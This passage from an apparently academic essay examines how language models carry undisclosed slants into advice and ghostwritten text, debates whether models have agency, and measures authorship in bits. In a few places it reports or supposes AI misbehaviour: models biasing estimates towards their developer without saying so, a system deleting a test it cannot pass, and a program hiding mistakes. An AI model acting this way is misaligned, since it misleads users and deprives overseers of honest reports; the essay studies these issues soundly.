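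All six models argued either side almost perfectly when asked, so all of them could set their own positions aside. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training determines how much of a model's position comes out in its advice, whether or not the developer intended it. This is probably right, but the models differ in both training text and post-training, so comparing Grok with Ministral doesn't separate the influence of the people who wrote the text from that of the developers. The before-and-after comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues isolates the developers' influence better.

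A model was also much more likely to criticise a user's position one-sidedly when it had picked the opposite side (46% of replies) than when it had picked the same side (16%). In 85% of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own, but the slant in these replies was not always hidden. Grok's "No" counts as undisclosed because it doesn't include a phrase like "in my view", though its position is obvious. Its problem is that it presents an opinion as fact. Claude's gentle replies to the rent question are better examples of hidden slant, because a user could read one without noticing that it favours a side.

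A slant may also favour a company. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular firm. Claude models gave a lower probability of collapse when the firm was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate itself was biased. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google, its developer.

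Gemini's result makes it unlikely that companies simply build their models to favour them. Betley and colleagues suspect a weakness in training methods, because a single answer doesn't reveal the bias. If Claude gave a 30% chance of a collapse, to use made-up figures, a rater couldn't tell that it would have given 40% for a rival. The investor couldn't tell either without asking again with the name changed.

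### Opinions under the user's name

Users can at least recognise a model's advice as somebody else's words. But when a model drafts a text for a user to sign, readers will take any slant in it for the user's own opinion.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

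The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and mostly made small changes. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. But the AI versions made them seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. Most of them had said they did not want a model to make their political views look more extreme.

The AI paragraphs differed less from the writer's own when the writer supplied more, as the example of Amir suggests they should. Averaged over 20 qualities that readers rated, the difference was 10.5 points when the model had only a number and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. Giving the model the writer's full paragraph roughly halved the difference, to 6.0 points when its task was to "improve" the text and 4.8 when it was to "rewrite" it.

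Some of the AI paragraphs may have been more accurate than the writers' own. In about half the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. The study compares how the two texts come across, and a hesitant writer's own paragraph may understate what she thinks. Writers who seemed unusually unsure in their own words gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. This may have been a fair correction for some of the hesitant writers, but it misrepresented any who were hesitant because they hadn't made up their minds.

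Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. A notice warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help significantly either. Having the model write several versions and automatically choosing the one that best matched the writer's stance cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, partly because it no longer made them seem as clear and confident.

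The three companies' models shifted readers' impressions in almost entirely the same direction, probably because all three companies train their models to produce text that people like, and the writers in the study liked it too. A developer who offered a more faithful assistant might lose customers to one who didn't. Users' preferences therefore help keep the slant in place, which makes it harder to argue that users are victims of a hidden slant.

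### Whether a slant changes minds

A model might also change what its users believe. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, reports this effect in an early experiment with 1,506 people. Some of them wrote about social media with an assistant that the researchers had deliberately made to favour one side. It is harder to tell whether a model's ordinary leanings have the same effect.

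Aldahoul and colleagues tested the difference on 1,523 Americans. On each of four topics, such as gun control, participants said whether they supported a proposal, either after discussing it with a model for three minutes or without any conversation. The researchers picked models whose answers leaned clearly left or right on that topic. They told some models to argue for a side and others only to stay on the subject.

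Models that were not instructed to argue for a side had no detectable persuasive effect (−0.2 percentage points). Instructions to argue for a side increased the effect by 10.6 points. The average effect across all models was 3.5 points, but it came from the models that somebody had told to persuade, so it is not evidence that a model's political leanings influence users.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), by contrast, found that after spoken conversations with a model about feminism, participants had moved towards the view that it has not gone far enough, even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. Models told to argue for that view also argued more coherently than models told to argue that feminism has gone too far, which tended to hedge and change the subject. The paper suggests that models may argue better for positions their training favours, whatever the merits of those positions.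 Pradhan and colleagues found no such weakness when models wrote a single argument on request, so the weakness may appear only when a person keeps arguing back.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which is typical. People may hold firmer views on gun control than on feminism, and a yes-or-no answer can miss a change of opinion that falls short of changing sides. There is much better evidence that deliberate steering changes opinions than that a model's default lean does. That makes the person who writes a chatbot's standing instructions especially important. This person has a definite intention and can reach every user at once, usually through instructions the users can't read.

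Warning people that a model is biased might protect them from its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had first read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party. But the model was arguing for the consensus among academic economists against a popular misconception, so a warning that protects people from propaganda may also stop them from accepting a correction. Recognising the bias without a warning may protect people less. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and others in which partisan models changed people's opinions and how they divided up a budget, even against their own party's line. Participants who recognised the bias had little protection from it.

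Developers can't solve the problem by making a model perfectly neutral. As Bhat and colleagues note, even an assistant with no declared opinion has to offer some framings, examples and arguments rather than others. If Amir asks about renting, the reply has to start with "throwing money away", "keeping your freedom" or some other framing.

### Laundering and lawsuits

Rubel, Castro and Pham define agency laundering as using a system to obscure one's part in a matter for which one is already responsible. Agency smuggling can happen without anyone doing this. The developers whose models drifted to the political left were not using the models to obscure their role, and users may never have asked where the lean came from.

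Suppose a mortgage broker instructs the chatbot on its website to recommend buying. Amir takes the advice as neutral, so this is already smuggling. If he later complains and the broker replies that an impartial AI assessed his case, it becomes laundering, because the broker is claiming impartiality to avoid explaining its own instruction. If the lean towards buying had come only from the training text and the broker hadn't known about it, the broker would not have laundered anything, though it might still owe Amir an apology for not checking.

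People could still argue about who is responsible even if everyone knew which company had made the model. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe, the chatbot gives people dangerous medical advice, and a government sues the company. The company replies that none of its staff wrote the advice, and that the users had typed messages of their own.

Both points may be true, but the complaint about advertising concerns what the company told the public. People at the company chose what to say, whether or not anyone there intended a particular sentence of the advice. People also chose the safeguards, and the test used for Amir would help here. Someone could send the same messages to the same model with stronger safeguards and see whether the dangerous replies disappear. If they do, the company played a part in those replies even though the user did too.

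### What the law of agency adds

The law of agency has long dealt with people who act through others. A *principal* and an *agent* agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a chatbot is not legally an agent, however independently it works. The rules for human agents are still a useful guide to what people can owe each other when one of them didn't choose the words.

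Responsibility doesn't require foresight. If a delivery driver crashes at work, his employer usually has to pay for the damage, even though nobody at the company chose or predicted the crash. The employer gains from the driver's work and has some control over how he does it. Developers and businesses similarly gain from a model's replies and have some control over them, so being unable to foresee most of those replies is a weak excuse.

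A principal can also adopt an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. This normally binds only people who knew the important facts, or who knew they might be missing some and went ahead anyway. The foundation manager had never looked at the theatre's budget when she signed a letter criticising it, but she had some warning because she knew she hadn't given the model a reason for the refusal. By analogy, her signature makes her answerable for the sentence about the budget even though she didn't think of it. A user has a better excuse if they sign a text with a slant that no ordinary reader could detect.

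Agents also owe their principals loyalty. A human adviser working for Amir would normally have to tell him about a commission from a house builder. It is unclear who a chatbot's principal would be under the same rule, because Amir types the question, the broker writes the standing instructions, and the developer controls the model. The law of agency works best when the principal is obvious, but these three parties may each have given the chatbot instructions that the others haven't seen.

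### The whole network

Some theorists think it is a mistake to look for a single owner of the agency. Bruno Latour's best-known example is a person holding a gun. Someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy may want to kill him once armed. Latour argued that the person and the gun together form a new actor with a new goal, so he rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the reply that people do. On this view, the advice to buy a flat belongs jointly to Amir, the developers, the raters, the writers and the program.

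The figures for Amir's question give this view some support. The developer's instruction mattered a great deal when Amir wrote one line and not at all when he mentioned moving abroad, so it makes little sense to assign the developer a fixed share of the advice. Similarly, in experiments where people rewrite or accept a model's paragraphs, the slant depends on what the user supplies, what the model adds and what the user then leaves in.

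But Amir can't question a network about its reasons, and a court can't order one to change. Spreading agency over everyone involved can also revive the missing-people charge, since a company would benefit from sharing the blame with several million writers. Latour's point is about how actions come about, and it doesn't follow that everyone involved in an action is equally answerable for it. The reviewer who accidentally helped to sell the kettle belongs to the network as much as the developer does, but only the developer could have tested and corrected the model.

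Farrell and colleagues observe that societies created institutions to limit the harm done by earlier social technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. These rules assigned duties to particular people without first settling who had really started a rumour or a bank run. A rule that businesses must publish their chatbots' standing instructions would work the same way. Amir could find out whether anyone had told the model to recommend buying, though he would still have to ask about any leanings of the model that nobody had written down.

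## Whether a language model has agency of its own

If nobody told Amir's chatbot to favour buying, the chatbot itself may seem to prefer it. Whether it could literally have a preference matters to the charge that people hand their agency to language models, because a model can take over agency only if it can have agency.

Someone who lets a model make her choices may have given her agency to the model, lost it, or passed it to the people who shaped the model. The same three things can happen when a ship's captain goes to bed. If he leaves the wheel to the mate, the mate steers. If he leaves it to nobody, the ship still ends up somewhere, but no one steers it there. If a passenger has secretly tied the wheel in place, the passenger has chosen the course.

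Whether a language model has agency of its own may depend on the system. Priya owns a bicycle shop. If she typed half a sentence about pricing bicycles into a base model, which has only learned to predict text, it would continue the sentence. If she asked a chatbot about prices, it would answer her question. The software industry also sells "agents", programs in which a language model uses tools, keeps notes and carries on working without further prompts. One evening Priya tells an agent to move her stock records from old spreadsheets into a new database, and goes home. Overnight it finds that forty bicycles each have two different prices. It keeps the lower price each time, although Priya would have kept the higher one, then writes a note about this and carries on with the task.

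### The argument from living things

Barandiaran and Almendros, in *Transforming Agency*, would deny that any of these systems is an autonomous agent. They set three conditions, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets. It continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings (individuality). It has to keep doing this or die, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks (normativity). It reaches the sugar by changing its own movement rather than by drifting (interactional asymmetry).

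The last condition is needed because a living thing with its own norms doesn't always act. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement may be just what the patient needs, but the nurse did it. The norms needn't be biological. People's habits support one another and form an identity, such as being a philosopher, which can make someone struggle over a sentence that has nothing to do with staying alive.

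ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed network that processes it, or the hardware, which could just as well run something else. ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because nothing it writes puts its existence at risk, and developers chose the measure of error that training reduced. It does a little better on interactional asymmetry. It needs a prompt to start, but each word it produces affects the next, and notes, plans and tools extend this much further. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a plain GPT model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs so he can keep pursuing a goal. They think notes, plans and tools bring a model closer to being the source of what it does, but give it neither individuality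 nor norms.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described language models as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros think the opposite, that the models contain a great deal of intelligence, which came from the people who wrote the training text, but no agency. They leave open whether some future digital system could be an agent.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, sees almost no chance of that with programs on ordinary computers. He would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", because he thinks programs can imitate what living things do without doing it. He gives three reasons:

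- Organisms make themselves. The enzymes in a cell help to produce one another, and nobody gave the cell the aim of keeping this going. A program's aims always come from someone else.
- Organisms can't separate their software from their hardware. A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes fold into a working shape only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Engineers design computers so that almost any program can run on them.
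- Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is. A program receives explicit data and a well-defined problem.

Jaeger argues that more data or a bigger network wouldn't give a language model agency, because agency depends on how a system is organised and not on its size. He accepts that a program can simulate something that produces itself, but thinks the simulation would always leave out part of what a living thing can do.

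Jaeger's third reason has held up least well. Priya's instructions didn't mention double prices, so the program had to deal with an ambiguity that nobody had defined for it. Jaeger could reply that it only applied patterns from its training, but shopkeepers also apply familiar patterns in much of what they do with messy records. His argument depends mostly on his first reason, the one he shares with Barandiaran and Almendros.

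Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply the same way of thinking to language. They argue that language is something living bodies do together, and deny that it is a finished thing that a large enough collection of text could capture. It needs embodiment, participation and precarity, meaning that the speakers have something to lose. In ordinary conversation, for instance, people often repair misunderstandings, and one study they cite found a request for clarification about every 84 seconds.

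Birhane and McGann's best example is "algospeak". Social media companies filter posts that contain certain words, so people write "unalive" for dead and "leg booty" for LGBT. They invent these words because the conversation matters to them, and others understand because they are in the same situation. Birhane and McGann doubt that a model would ever invent such words of its own accord. If models felt any such pressure, they argue, models would already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

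This is a welcome attempt at a test, since most arguments from life make no prediction about behaviour. But the test wouldn't settle much, because a company could train a chatbot to steer conversations towards its products, and the chatbot would still have nothing to lose. Some of Birhane and McGann's other evidence is out of date. They compare using a model to playing a video game, in that the user has to enter the model's world because the model can't enter the user's. But Priya's program read her files and changed the prices on her website.

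More generally, these arguments can't decide whether people can hand agency to a model. The bacterium passes the test that the program fails, but nobody could hand it the job of pricing bicycles, so being alive is not enough for taking over someone's choices. The arguments also don't show that being alive is necessary, because something other than Priya settled forty prices that night. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, treats agency as a spectrum and notes that producing goals and being intelligent can occur separately. A nematode worm generates its own goals with very little intelligence, while a language model has plenty of intelligence and generates no goals.

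### Agency without life or a mind

*Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) distinguishes two ways of finding out whether something is an agent. A physiologist would look inside it for the kind of mechanism that agency requires. A field biologist who had just discovered a new species would watch what it did and ask whether its behaviour made sense without supposing that it was acting. The arguments from life take the physiologist's approach.

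Philosophers who looked for a mechanism used to require, typically, the ability to act for reasons, and often language as well. Wong reports that many now reject this, partly because it excludes most animals. The philosopher Tyler Burge, for example, defends "primitive agency", which needs only coordinated behaviour by a whole organism. He thinks some single-celled creatures have it. If something without a mind can act, a language model's lack of a mind doesn't by itself stop it from acting. But Burge was writing about organisms, so his view removes only one obstacle to calling a language model an agent.

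The field biologist's approach has a weakness too, because people are bad at watching a chatbot neutrally. Macrine argues that throughout human evolution only living bodies could hold a fluent conversation, so brains learned to treat fluency as a sign of an agent. On this account, people will keep sensing an agent in a chatbot even when they know how it works. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of agency. A better test is whether a system finds another way to its goal when something blocks the first.

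Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a standard for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They say something is an agent if things can be *up to* it. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. In their model, three things always influence an agent's actions and goals: what it has learned and done as an individual, what it is able to do, and its surroundings. Its actions change these in turn. For example, a cat that has brought its owner running by breaking a glass may well try it again.

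A bacterium is not an agent by this standard. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a single-celled organism's reaction to light depends on its species, not on anything it has learned. The bacterium, Barandiaran and Almendros's usual example of an agent, therefore fails a test that was meant to be more generous to machines. The two standards measure different things, so neither is simply a weaker version of the other.

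Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil keep the idea of a threshold for agency, where other philosophers would speak only of degrees, because people treat agents differently from other things. We trust a colleague to understand why something would be wrong, whereas we only rely on a machine. In 2024 they concluded that language models had not crossed the threshold, but thought that combining a system that stores and retrieves memories with one that uses tools could help them do so.

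Priya's program has both. When it found another bicycle with two prices at three in the morning, its earlier note affected what it did. But the threshold also concerns goals. Priya gave the program its main goal at six o'clock, and that goal stayed the same all night. Only the smaller goals along the way depended on what had happened to the program.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, try to measure agency in degrees. They require that a system's actions spring from something like beliefs and desires, that they make sense given its picture of the world, and that an observer can trace them back to these causes. As a measure they use *empowerment*, which is the greatest amount of information that a system's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next:

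empowerment = max I(A; O)

A is the action, O is the resulting observation, I is the information A and O share, in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. A system with four possible actions has an empowerment of 2 bits if each action leads to a clearly different result, and zero if all four lead to the same result.

Wilson and colleagues give a worked example of a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese down one arm and an electric shock down the other. The agent can pick an arm straight away or look at a cue first. They alter its internal model of the maze to produce versions of the agent with zero, intermediate and high agency.

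A program that can edit files and change a website should score higher on this measure than a chatbot that can only display text. If Priya also gave the program her bank password, its empowerment would rise again, but its goals would be no more its own than before. Empowerment measures how much a system can bring about, which matters a great deal for safety, but not whose goals the system serves.

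### Playing a character and pursuing an end

A base model has learned from the writing of millions of people who wanted different things. It continues a ransom note as a kidnapper would and a sermon as a priest would. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner calls such models "agent smoothies" because they blend countless perspectives and have no lasting memories or goals. A model may reply angrily to an insult, but if the user then deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the quarrel remains. Some AI researchers therefore describe a base model as a *simulator*, which can produce the behaviour of characters who have goals without having those goals itself.

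Post-training may change this. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Suppose an engineer trains one chess network to predict grandmasters' moves, and another by letting it play and rewarding it for winning. The first, if it predicts well, will blunder where most grandmasters would. The second will look for the winning move, whether or not a grandmaster would find it. Both networks usually play as if they wanted to win, but the goal of winning explains the second one's behaviour much better.

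A language model begins like the first network. It becomes more like the second when developers reward it for writing code that passes a set of tests.

Reinforcement learning might instead make the model play one character more consistently, such as a diligent programmer. A simulated programmer should make a programmer's usual mistakes and give up about when a programmer would, whereas a system that aims to pass tests should sometimes do things that no conscientious programmer would do, such as deleting a test it can't pass. Real systems are probably a mixture, since they learned from human text before reinforcement learning. Even if a system clearly aimed to pass tests, that would show only that it directs its behaviour at an end, not that it cares about reaching it.

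Buckner suggests that it may be a mistake to ask whether the model itself has agency. He compares the model to inner speech, the silent self-talk that helps people plan. A child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the order of the steps. The rhyme helps organise her memory, attention and movements, but she is the one who ties the shoes. Similarly, if anything acted in Priya's shop, it was probably the whole program, with its notes, tools and repeated steps, and not the language model inside it.

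### What long tasks can show

The different standards give roughly these results:

| Standard | Base model | Chatbot | Program with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces and sustains itself | No | No | No |
| Has norms that arise from its own needs | No | No | No |
| Is the source of its interactions | No | Barely | Partly |
| Its own history affects what it does | No | Within a conversation, or longer if it stores notes | Yes |
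| Directs its behaviour at an end | Only in character | To some extent | Yes |

The entries for the program depend on how well such systems work, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the most useful evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is how long people with the right skills typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A program may need far less time. In METR's original measurements, time horizons doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities were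 still growing exponentially.

Barandiaran and Almendros warned that mistakes would pile up once no person was watching. In their example, a cook who gets 98% of a cake right could still leave a mixture of salt, flour and eggshells in the fridge. A program that got each step right 98% of the time, and could never recover from a mistake, would finish a 34-step task only about half the time. A job that takes a skilled person a working day normally has many more steps, so a program that finishes one must either make far fewer mistakes or find and repair them.

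If programs do repair their own mistakes, that weakens one of Barandiaran and Almendros's arguments about normativity. They observed that a model can often find its mistakes when someone asks, but doesn't do so unprompted. Self-repair doesn't affect their main argument, because the task still determines what counts as a mistake.

METR's results therefore support the bottom three rows of the table. After a single message, the program takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on how the earlier ones turned out. The results can't support the top two rows, because METR's staff set the tasks and decide what counts as success. A program with norms of its own might even do worse on these tasks, because it might prefer to do something else.

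Some of the new tasks required judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are relevant to agency because deciding what is worth testing is closer to setting one's own goals than writing code is. But they do not show that models lack agency, since most people, who are agents, would also design useless tests of AI systems.

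If directing behaviour towards a goal is enough for agency, Priya's program was like the mate. The program would have looked for another way to finish the job if the database had rejected the lower prices, and it settled a choice she would otherwise have made. If agency requires a living thing's norms, Priya lost her agency over the prices without anyone gaining it, because the developers did not know about her bicycles. On either view, another person would have chosen the prices only if the developers had told the program to prefer lower ones.

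### Goals that came from somewhere else

Having goals that came from outside doesn't rule out agency, because if it did, nobody would have any. Evolution made Priya want food and company, her father taught her to hate waste, and she grew up in a town that expects shopkeepers to be fair. The case against machine agency often relies on the fact that a program's goals came from outside, but that fact alone doesn't show that the program lacks agency.

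The comparison with evolution also makes it harder to say, as Jaeger does, that a program always acts on someone's behalf. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because it led them to have children, but people now satisfy that desire while using contraception. Training may similarly leave a model with tendencies that its developers never wanted. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) discusses *instrumental goals*, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goals it was given. It treats a case of deception by an AI system as anecdotal evidence that such goals exist. A program that hid its mistakes to finish a job would not be doing what its user or its developer wanted.

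Defenders of the argument from life can reply that what matters is what a living thing does with its norms, wherever they came from. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a being that can create its own norms can also adopt other people's commands as its own, though it may also revolt. Priya made her father's thrift part of how she ran the shop. If she found it had led her to sell worn brake pads, she could decide he was wrong, and she would live with the results.

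This is a good answer to the claim that people and programs are in the same position, but it combines two abilities, remaking oneself and revising one's standards, and something could have one without the other. A bacterium constantly remakes itself, which keeps sugar good for it, but it can't reconsider whether to like sugar. A program might be able to revise its standards without remaking itself. Suppose Priya's program finds an invoice showing that the higher prices are the recent ones. It changes its note from "keep the lower price" to "keep the latest price" and corrects all forty. It has revised one standard in light of another, accuracy, much as Priya gave up some thrift for safety.

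The difference is how far the revision can go. Priya could come to doubt almost any of her values, though not all of them at once. The program's most general tendencies come from training and normally stay fixed while it works. If it began to revise them, its developers would probably call this a fault and retrain it. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of full agency may be an intended safety feature. So today's programs keep their basic goals partly because developers want them to, and the fact that they do is weak evidence that no program could rewrite its own.

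Norms might also arise among models without anyone writing them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions with nobody coordinating them. It argues that researchers who look only for human capacities will miss any norms that work differently in machines, and that they should look for regularities in how groups of models behave. Such regularities could show that models follow norms nobody gave them, but not that it matters to a model whether anyone follows those norms.

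The argument from life remains strongest on this point. If the lower prices ruin the shop, Priya will have to find another way to pay her rent, while the program can be used on someone else's spreadsheets.

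## Entropy smuggling: where the unspecified part of a text comes from

Priya never told her program what to do about bicycles with two prices, so the program filled the gap. A language model usually fills many more gaps when it generates a text. Suppose Omar enters his local library's short-story competition. He types "Write a 500-word story about a retired postman who finds an undelivered letter in his shed and finally delivers it" into a chatbot and submits the result under his own name. He didn't specify the postman's name, the person who opens the door or the last line, but the judges will assume he chose all three.

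Someone who accuses Omar of entropy smuggling might mean that the judges mistake variation from a random number generator for choice or creativity. Or they might mean that the story contains far more than he specified, and that the rest passes for his thought, whatever its source. The second complaint is easier to quantify.

### Entropy and temperature

Srivastava used Shannon's entropy, not Stiegler's, to measure doubt about who wrote a text. The same formula works for any uncertain outcome:

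H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each p is the probability of one possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a little under half a bit.

Suppose Omar's story has reached "The door opened, and he saw a", and only three words can follow: "woman" with probability 0.7, "man" with 0.2 and "child" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.16 bits. Changing the temperature changes the odds, and the entropy with them:

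| Temperature | "woman" | "man" | "child" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.51 bits |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 bits |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.47 bits |

At temperature zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, a woman opens the door every time and the entropy is zero. (Commercial services may still vary slightly at this setting for technical reasons, as Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, point out.)

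### Three thousand bits from a twenty-word prompt

English text is partly predictable, so it carries fewer bits than its length suggests. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured this with a guessing game. A volunteer guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each mistake. In one 129-character passage, the volunteer got 89 characters right. Most mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where the writer could have continued in several ways.

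If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character of English text would carry about 4.75 bits. Shannon had people guess the next character after seeing the previous 100, and from their guesses he estimated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. He settled on roughly one bit, though his samples were small.

Researchers can now run the same game on far more text by using language models. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a model to predict 925 stories from Reddit. The result was 3.7 bits per token, or about one bit per character. Children's stories were more predictable than this and poems less so. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also got results within Shannon's bounds when models were given 100 characters. But for web pages and Wikipedia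 articles, the figure kept falling as the models were given more text, up to about 10,000 characters, so one bit may be too high for long texts. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimated, without a language model, 0.77 bits per character for prose in old books and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5.

One bit per character is therefore a reasonable round number. Omar's story has about 3,000 characters including spaces, so it carries about 3,000 bits. His prompt has about 120 characters, so it supplied at most about 120 bits, or 4% of the total. Shannon's bounds would put the story between 1,800 and 3,900 bits, but the prompt's share would stay the same because its bit count would change in proportion.

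If Omar asks for eight drafts and picks the best, he adds at most three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. He would have to read 1,024 drafts to add ten bits this way. Someone using Loom, the branching tool, adds up to 20 bits by choosing one of four continuations at each of ten points. Rewriting is much more efficient, since a new last line of 100 characters could add about 100 bits.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned this kind of accounting into a formula:

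human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

I(y) measures, in bits, how surprising the finished text y is to the model without the user's input x, and I(y|x) measures how surprising it is with that input. If a text carries 1,000 bits of surprise without the prompt and 850 with it, the user contributed 15%. Applied to real ChatGPT conversations, the formula put the user's contribution at 92.86% for one editing request and 16.14% for one creative writing request. These figures can be higher than Omar's 4% partly because a language model predicts generated text better than Shannon's volunteer would, which makes the total, I(y), smaller.

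The researchers also asked people which of two texts came more from its user. People's answers matched the formula's scores in 96% of 1,500 pairs, but the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores, which would have been the hardest to judge.

### Where the other bits come from

Shannon imagined sending someone a passage with a dash in place of every letter a volunteer had guessed correctly. An exact twin of the volunteer could restore the passage by making the same guesses, though an ordinary reader couldn't. The message didn't need to include the missing letters because anyone with the twin's knowledge of English could predict them.

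A language model at temperature zero works like the twin. Anyone with an exact copy of the model and its settings could recover all 500 words of Omar's story from his prompt. Nothing is chosen at random, so the roughly 2,900 bits that Omar didn't supply must come from the trained model, and ultimately from the people who wrote its training text and the developers who set its defaults.

At ordinary settings chance does contribute, though less than one might expect. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about what comes next. In one set of models writing stories, post-training cut this number from 4.05 to 2.17, which means that the entropy of each token fell from about 2.0 bits to 1.1. Omar's story is about 750 tokens long, so the random draws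 would supply some 800 bits:

| Source | Temperature zero | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's prompt | up to 120 bits | up to 120 bits |
| Chance | 0 | about 800 bits |
| The trained model | about 2,900 bits | about 2,100 bits |

These figures combine measurements from different models and texts, so only their rough sizes are meaningful. They suggest that the model's defaults determine much more of the story than the random number generator does.

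Other results from Yang and colleagues also suggest that random sampling has little effect on what a post-trained model writes. On science questions, a large base model scored 19% lower with the worst of several sampling settings than with the best, while its post-trained version scored only 3% lower. The branching factor also tends to shrink as a text goes on, because the model conditions on more of its own words, so the draws near the start of Omar's story probably affect it more than those near the end.

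Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, likewise found that temperature made little difference to the entropy of essays from 18 models, and that the essays had lower entropy than human writing. This evidence is weaker because the method considered at most six characters at a time and, at the highest temperature, produced negative entropies, which are impossible.

### One bit can hold the whole decision

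The decisive objection to counting bits is that they don't measure importance. The foundation manager chose between granting and refusing, which is one bit at most. If her foundation refuses nine applications in ten, a refusal carries only 0.15 bits, because it was expected. Her 200-word letter carries about 1,200 bits. By this measure she contributed almost nothing, even though she made the decision that the letter was about.

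The sentence that blamed the theatre's budget began with a draw that had a one-in-five chance, or 2.3 bits. Those bits did more harm than the hundreds that determined how the letter thanked the theatre and wished it well.

A text can also carry many bits and mean nothing. 3,000 letters and spaces chosen uniformly at random would carry more than 14,000 bits, nearly five times as many as the story. Xie and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't capture creativity or originality. They also warn that selecting and editing generated text can be an important creative contribution, which matters for copyright.

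A human author doesn't deliberately choose every bit of a text either. A novelist may write "he wiped his feet" out of habit and never think about it again. But the habit is hers, and if an editor asks whether this postman would wipe his feet, she can answer from what she knows about him. Omar might also have an answer if he has read the story carefully, but if he has only skimmed it, he would be working it out for the first time.

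The charge of entropy smuggling is fair when a reader relies on part of a text as a person's judgement or invention and the person credited with it supplied neither, not merely when a user left most of the text unspecified. The theatre's director relied on the reason for the refusal in this way, but not on the choice between "Dear" and "Hello". The judges at the library rely on much more of Omar's story, because they are supposed to reward what he invented. A hotel that uses the same chatbot to describe its car park owes its guests accurate directions, but they are unlikely to care who thought of the wording.

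### Creativity with a random ingredient

Suppose the model samples "child", which has a one-in-ten chance at temperature 1. A small girl takes the letter, which was addressed to her late grandmother, and the judges praise Omar's decision to have her open the door, although she came from a random draw.

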